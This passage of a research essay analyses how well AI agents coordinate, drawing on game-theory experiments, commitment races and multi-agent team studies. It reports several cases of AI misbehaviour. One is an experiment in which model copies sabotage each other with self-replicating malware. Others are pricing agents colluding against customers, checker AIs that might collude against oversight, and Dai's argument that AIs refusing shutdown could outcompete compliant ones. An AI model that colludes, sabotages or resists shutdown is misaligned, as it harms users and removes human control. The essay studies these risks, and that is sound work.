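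Many of the models signalled anyway. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that nothing favoured either meaning, then turned the light on to signal a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that a light naturally meant a dog. Each model had thought about its partner but assumed the partner would make the same association.

GPT-5.2 did worse when the prompt told it that its partner was an identical copy. The share of runs in which it removed the wall fell from about 75% to about 5%. In the rest, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, chose the safe plan without being told this. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but it made some smaller models coordinate worse because they more often imagined a convention that didn't exist.

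A short written principle helped more reliably. When Hayler and colleagues told all the agents to avoid actions that depend on an arbitrary convention, the agents consistently removed the wall. The principle reduced failures in six of nine tasks for Grok 4.1 Fast and five of nine for GPT-5.2. But when agents could have built a convention during play, the principle made them too cautious to try. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, it also did worse than theory-of-mind prompts, both when agents had to separate and when they had to meet.

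People often solve such problems with focal points. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the questions from Bardsley's 2010 experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When the task was to match a partner, a main group of seven open-weight models kept up with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the models favoured central options while people used a wider range of cues.

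Extra reasoning didn't improve the models' coordination and sometimes reduced it. GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then picked the first option in the list, which can't work as a focal point when each player sees the list in a different order. Asking the models to choose the option most salient to people had little effect. Asking for the most culturally relevant option raised their coordination to human level or above, even among different models. The models already had the knowledge they needed, and changing the wording of the prompt helped them use it more than extra reasoning did.

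### Cooperating readily, coordinating poorly

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier studies that language models "cooperate readily but coordinate poorly". Those studies only partly support this claim.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 144 types of two-player game for ten rounds each. The models scored well in games like the prisoner's dilemma, but GPT-4 did so largely by defecting. Once its partner had defected, it never cooperated again, even if the partner cooperated in every later round. It began to forgive when told that the other player could make mistakes. Van Duijn and colleagues also report this behaviour, and say that in experiments by Fontana and colleagues, Llama 3 was uncooperative unless its opponent always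 cooperated.

The evidence that language models coordinate poorly is better but dated. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4, playing the Battle of the Sexes, failed to take turns with a partner that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 could predict the alternation, and it coordinated better when prompted to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. One step of modelling helped here because the partner followed a simple pattern. The study allowed the models only one token (roughly a word) per answer, so they had no room to reason in writing. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination in the same game by the last round, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

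Van Duijn and colleagues also cite benchmarks as confirmation, but none of the ten games they list for one of these, GTBench, resembles the Battle of the Sexes. A much larger comparison contradicts the general claim. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37% for people in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Coordination rates varied much less, from 62% to 85%. A model's cooperation was better predicted by which company trained it than by its size or reasoning ability.

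Messages don't reliably solve these problems. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), messages consistently helped models coordinate in the prisoner's dilemma, but the trend reversed in the Battle of the Sexes, where GPT-4o did markedly better without them. The researchers ran fewer trials of that game, and results varied widely between models and languages. When both players can send messages, each can announce the outcome it prefers, and they still have to decide who yields.

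### Predicting a partner and caring about it

The wide range of cooperation rates suggests that models differ in their goals as well as in how they predict others. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) varied goals and prediction separately in simulated agents that are not language models. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each gave weight λ to its partner's payoff and 1 − λ to its own. Some also inferred their partner's character from its moves, including how much it cared about others.

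For an agent that looks only at the current round, cooperating is better than defecting by

5λ − 1 − *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the partner cooperates. If λ is above 0.4, cooperating is better whatever the partner does, and if λ is below 0.2, defecting is. A prediction about the partner can change the better choice only in between.

With λ at 0, agents never achieved mutual cooperation, whether or not they inferred their partner's character. When two agents with λ at 0.6 inferred each other's character, both cooperated in 95% of rounds. This contrast is partly built into the design, because a high enough λ makes cooperation each agent's best response.

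Albarracin and colleagues call the effect of inference modest. Inference added at most about 6 percentage points when they varied one agent's λ and kept its partner's at 0.7. When both agents had a λ of 0.4, however, it raised mutual cooperation from 28.5% to 53%. Concern for the partner still had a larger effect, since raising both agents' λ from 0.3 to 0.5 increased mutual cooperation from 19.5% to 83%.

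An agent whose concern for its partner (λ) was 0.6 ended up 4.99 points per round behind a selfish partner. It kept cooperating even when it inferred that the partner would defect, because its λ was fixed.

Whether looking further ahead increased cooperation depended on the partner. Against tit for tat, an agent with λ at 0.3 cooperated 47% of the time when it considered only the current round, and 95% when it also considered the next. Against a partner with the same λ that looked only at the current round, planning three rounds ahead reduced mutual cooperation from 19.5% to 14.1%. Tit for tat responds to cooperation by cooperating in the next round, whereas the other partner's next move hardly depended on the agent's last one.

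## What reasoning depth implies for forecasts of coordination between AI systems

Some people expect advanced AI systems to coordinate far better than humans can, while others expect new kinds of conflict. Both forecasts depend partly on how well the systems will need to predict each other.

### The case for easy coordination

The optimistic forecast owes much to the computer engineer Wei Dai. In *trade or merge?* (2008), Dai compared AIs with companies, which can cooperate by trading or merging. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each side lacks information. Merging avoids some of these problems, but people inside the new company still pursue their own interests. Dai suggested that AIs might find merging more attractive, because two of them could create a third to pursue their combined goals. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability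 to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai thought it likely that AIs would coordinate more easily than people and on a larger scale, perhaps by combining their utility functions, the numerical scores they give to outcomes.

Merging two AIs removes the need for mutual modelling, because only one agent is left. But before merging, the two must agree on how much weight each one's goals will get, and each must trust the new AI to keep to the agreement.

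AIs might also read each other's code. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a question posted in 2023, calls it increasingly plausible that AIs won't have explicit utility functions, and compares reading another AI's code to people coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. The second objection has more force against proofs than against grounded simulation, which doesn't require an AI to interpret the other's code. But the AI would still need the other's full set of parameters, and evidence that the other is really using them.

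Training could also help agents coordinate. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will replace today's elaborate prompts with training for teamwork. Agents that learn shared habits in training would have less to work out about each other during a task, and neither this route to coordination nor the earlier ones require unbounded depth.

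### The case for conflict

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish miscoordination between agents with the same goal from conflict between agents with different goals. To demonstrate miscoordination, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to move left, following an Indian convention. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. As with the British and American drivers, a single message could help where extra steps of reasoning would not.

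Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become less common as AIs get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They are less hopeful about bargaining. An agent that doesn't know how badly the other needs a deal can demand more only by accepting a greater risk of refusal, and deeper modelling may not reveal information that the other agent benefits from hiding. The pessimistic forecast is therefore strongest while agents are still dividing the gains, and Dai's once they have agreed on what to do.

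### Races to commit

Better prediction could make bargaining worse. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents who care only about consequences may rush to make commitments before they have thought enough.

Suppose two AIs want the same resource. If they compromise, each gets 3. If one insists and the other gives way, the one that insists gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both insist, they fight and each gets 0.

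1. If the second AI learns that the first will insist whatever happens, it gives way, because 1 is better than 0.
2. The first AI foresees this, so it can get 5 instead of 3 by committing itself to insist.
3. The commitment works only if the second AI learns of it before making its own, so the first AI has a reason to commit at once.
4. The second AI can reason in the same way. If either keeps thinking, it may discover that the other has already committed, and then it can get no more than 1.
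5. If both commit before learning about each other, both get 0.

"Before" refers to the order in which each AI learns and decides, not to clock time. An AI that discovers a commitment by simulating its rival is in the same position as one that watched the rival make it. An AI that gives in to whatever it predicts can therefore end up worse off by predicting better. Similarly, in Alaoui and colleagues' concert game, the player both considered less sophisticated tended to get his favourite.

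Thinking harder about whether to commit doesn't remove the problem. If two AIs that both wait will compromise, then choosing between committing and waiting is the same game as before. Committing has a higher expected payoff for any AI that thinks its rival is less than two-thirds likely to commit. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each commits two-thirds of the time, they fight in 44% of cases, and each averages 1.67 instead of the 3 it would get from compromise.

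Even AIs that only want fair treatment could fight. Kokotajlo imagines two that commit to punishing bullies but define bullying by different bargaining rules. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose they have 100 units to divide, and the first AI can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each AI 50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first 33.3 and the second 66.7. If each AI commits to the rule that favours it, their demands total 116.7 units.

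Kokotajlo argues that AIs capable of such commitments might still fail to foresee the disaster. They would weigh the value of more thought against the advantage of committing first, and so might commit before they were wise enough to do it well. He is not certain that the problem is big. A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, proposed that an AI should not simulate its rival until it has made its own commitment. Four days later the author reported a potentially fatal flaw, though the method might still stop a small overlap between demands from escalating. Not simulating its rival protects an AI from pressure, but it can't make the two AIs' commitments compatible.

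The race also requires a conflict of interest and commitments that others can believe. If the agents share a goal, moving first helps everyone, because one can announce its action and the rest can follow. If their code is hidden, each will find the other's threats and promises harder to believe. Readable code therefore supports both forecasts, since FairBot uses it to make a conditional promise and an extortionist could use it to make a threat.

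### Evidence from teams of AI agents

Experiments with realistic tasks suggest that AI teams often fail for reasons other than shallow modelling. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. Each team wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The manager split the work into eight parts, and the coders could not message each other.

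Each set-up typically had about 30 runs. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. But when the task was to recommend news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all, 3 points. More capable models are therefore not consistently better or worse in teams.

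The agents in each team had the same goal, so competing interests don't explain the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute it to divided responsibility. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task. The most reliable remedy was to give everyone a written safety specification and make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, none of which required any agent to predict its teammates more deeply.

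Agents that work for different people also have competing goals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) ran 77 scenarios in which several users shared a resource, and compared teams with one agent per user against a single coordinator that served everyone. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents could message each other.

| Shared resource | Measure | Separate agents | One coordinator | An effective remedy |
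|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of best possible value | 30% | 64% | A lead agent that ranks jobs by value |
| Queue for software changes | Share of best possible value | 81% | 92% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | Instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on second-hand information |

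In a fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, coordinators honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as teams did. The request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent acted before the message entered its working context. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 45.5% of the time with no changes and 73.1% of the time when the system blocked orders until the agent had read its messages.

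The coordinator had to weigh the same competing requests, so conflict between users can't be the whole explanation. Using separate agents also divided the information and the responsibility. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. The successful remedies gave agents a shared priority, a leader or the latest message, and none added a layer of nested prediction. But Paliskara and colleagues did not vary the depth of reasoning, so deeper modelling might also have helped.

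An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives more reason to think that modelling matters. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, without being told about the other copies. Every model tested quickly assumed that the other copies were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them, in some cases with self-replicating malware. Across 120 runs per model, copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce 98% of the time, while in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 the conflict ended by force or was never settled.

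Anthropic suspects that successful agents foresee how others will react and know when to stop and ask a person, but the experiment didn't separate these abilities. In many successful runs, the agents recognised that the others were following conflicting instructions rather than acting out of hostility, which takes about one step of mutual modelling.

### A forecast for two pairs of AIs

The table applies these findings to two copies of one model and to two models from different developers that can't inspect each other's code. It starts from a single round in which the models in each pair share a goal and can't communicate.

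| Factor | Two copies | Different developers, hidden code |
|---|---|---|
| Shared signals | Help, especially if they assign different roles | Help more, because the models share fewer habits |
| Similarity | Helps them match, but makes it harder to choose different actions | Weaker in both respects |
| Readability | Adds little to what each can infer from itself | Its absence rules out proofs and simulation, but makes threats less credible |
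| Repetition | Helps once chance or a role makes them act differently | Helps each learn the other's habits, but less if both know the last round |
| More agents | Hurts | Probably hurts more |
| Conflict of interest | Hurts, even between copies | Hurts most |

Copies of a model should coordinate well when they need to choose the same action. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of 13 models that it was playing one round against a copy of itself, with no messages. A score of 0 meant the worst symmetric equilibrium, and a score of 1 meant the best joint outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 1.00 across game sizes in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged at least 0.86 in four types but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, which included the prisoner's dilemma.

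Several smaller open-weight models scored below −0.5 when copies of the same model had to choose different actions, because the copies kept making the same choice. The two frontier models did much better. Independent copies with identical information can differ only by chance, so the frontier models probably used some difference between the players, such as their positions in the payoff table. Forecasts of how well copies will coordinate should therefore depend on whether anything distinguishes them. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their separate versions of a project the same name.

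Coordination is harder to forecast in larger groups of copies. In groups of four to six with three possible actions, most of the open-weight models that Sinishaw and colleagues tested scored below 0 in nearly every type of game, but the researchers didn't test the frontier models in groups. In Anthropic's software projects with 10 to 80 agents, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most clashes by rarely working on each other's files. They therefore had less need to predict each other, but this approach wouldn't help with a task they couldn't divide.

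Models from different developers should make the same choice less often when they can't communicate. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family were better at choosing the same focal point. If the models share a goal, one message or a public rule should close most of this gap. When a task requires different choices, models from different developers might even do better than copies of one model, since they are less likely to make the same choice by default.

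When AI systems' interests conflict, whether they cooperate probably depends more on their goals than on their reasoning depth. Affonso compared fairly old models with very different cooperation rates and found no consistent difference between developers in strategic depth. Across successive generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% in a series of small OpenAI models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in a series of Google models, so a developer's previous model is a poor guide to its next. Repeating the game also didn't help all models equally. In the last of ten rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro, which had cooperated in most earlier rounds, always defected.

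One uncooperative partner can be enough to end cooperation. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four older open-weight models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. When asked only for an action, three always cooperated with copies of themselves, and the smallest, Llama-3-8B, nearly always defected. The larger models also sustained cooperation with each other, but cooperation collapsed when any of them played Llama-3-8B. Their automatic cooperation disappeared when neutral labels replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect", so their success in a famous game is weak evidence that they would succeed in an unfamiliar one.

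Two copies of a model with a shared goal will probably coordinate well when they need to make the same choice, and when they need to divide work if they have distinct roles. Two models from different developers will probably need a message or a public rule, and also a way to enforce a deal if their interests conflict. The evidence doesn't suggest that more than a step or two of mutual modelling would make the main difference in either case.

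### What would change the forecast

The most useful test would pair current models from different developers on unfamiliar games with neutral labels and no messages. If they matched each other's choices almost as often as copies of the same model do, similar training data would be giving them enough common ground, and forecasts should treat coordination between different developers' models as more likely. If they failed even with messages and a shared goal, forecasts should treat it as less likely.

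Researchers could also vary reasoning depth in a task like the sepsis project while keeping each agent's information and responsibilities the same. If prompting agents to predict their teammates' predictions worked as well as appointing a safety lead, depth would deserve more weight in forecasts. To test for commitment races, researchers could let agents choose between binding themselves early and learning more first. Kokotajlo's worry would look less serious if more capable agents usually waited or made commitments they could renegotiate. Reliable ways to verify what a neural network will do would make both promises and threats between developers' models more credible.

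### Who gains from better coordination

Better coordination between AIs can help people, as when agents agree a truce or find an urgent patient an appointment, but it can also harm them, as when pricing agents collude against customers. According to Hammond and colleagues, after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to collude. In Anthropic's simulated market, three to eight agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, watching a public list was enough for them to match prices to the penny.

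The same ability could weaken human oversight. Like Duclaux and colleagues, Hammond and colleagues warn that AIs meant to check each other might collude, which would undermine many proposals for AI safety. Dai argued that an AI that lets people shut it down may be unable to merge with one that doesn't, so if merging brings a large advantage, AIs that accept human control could lose out to those that refuse it.
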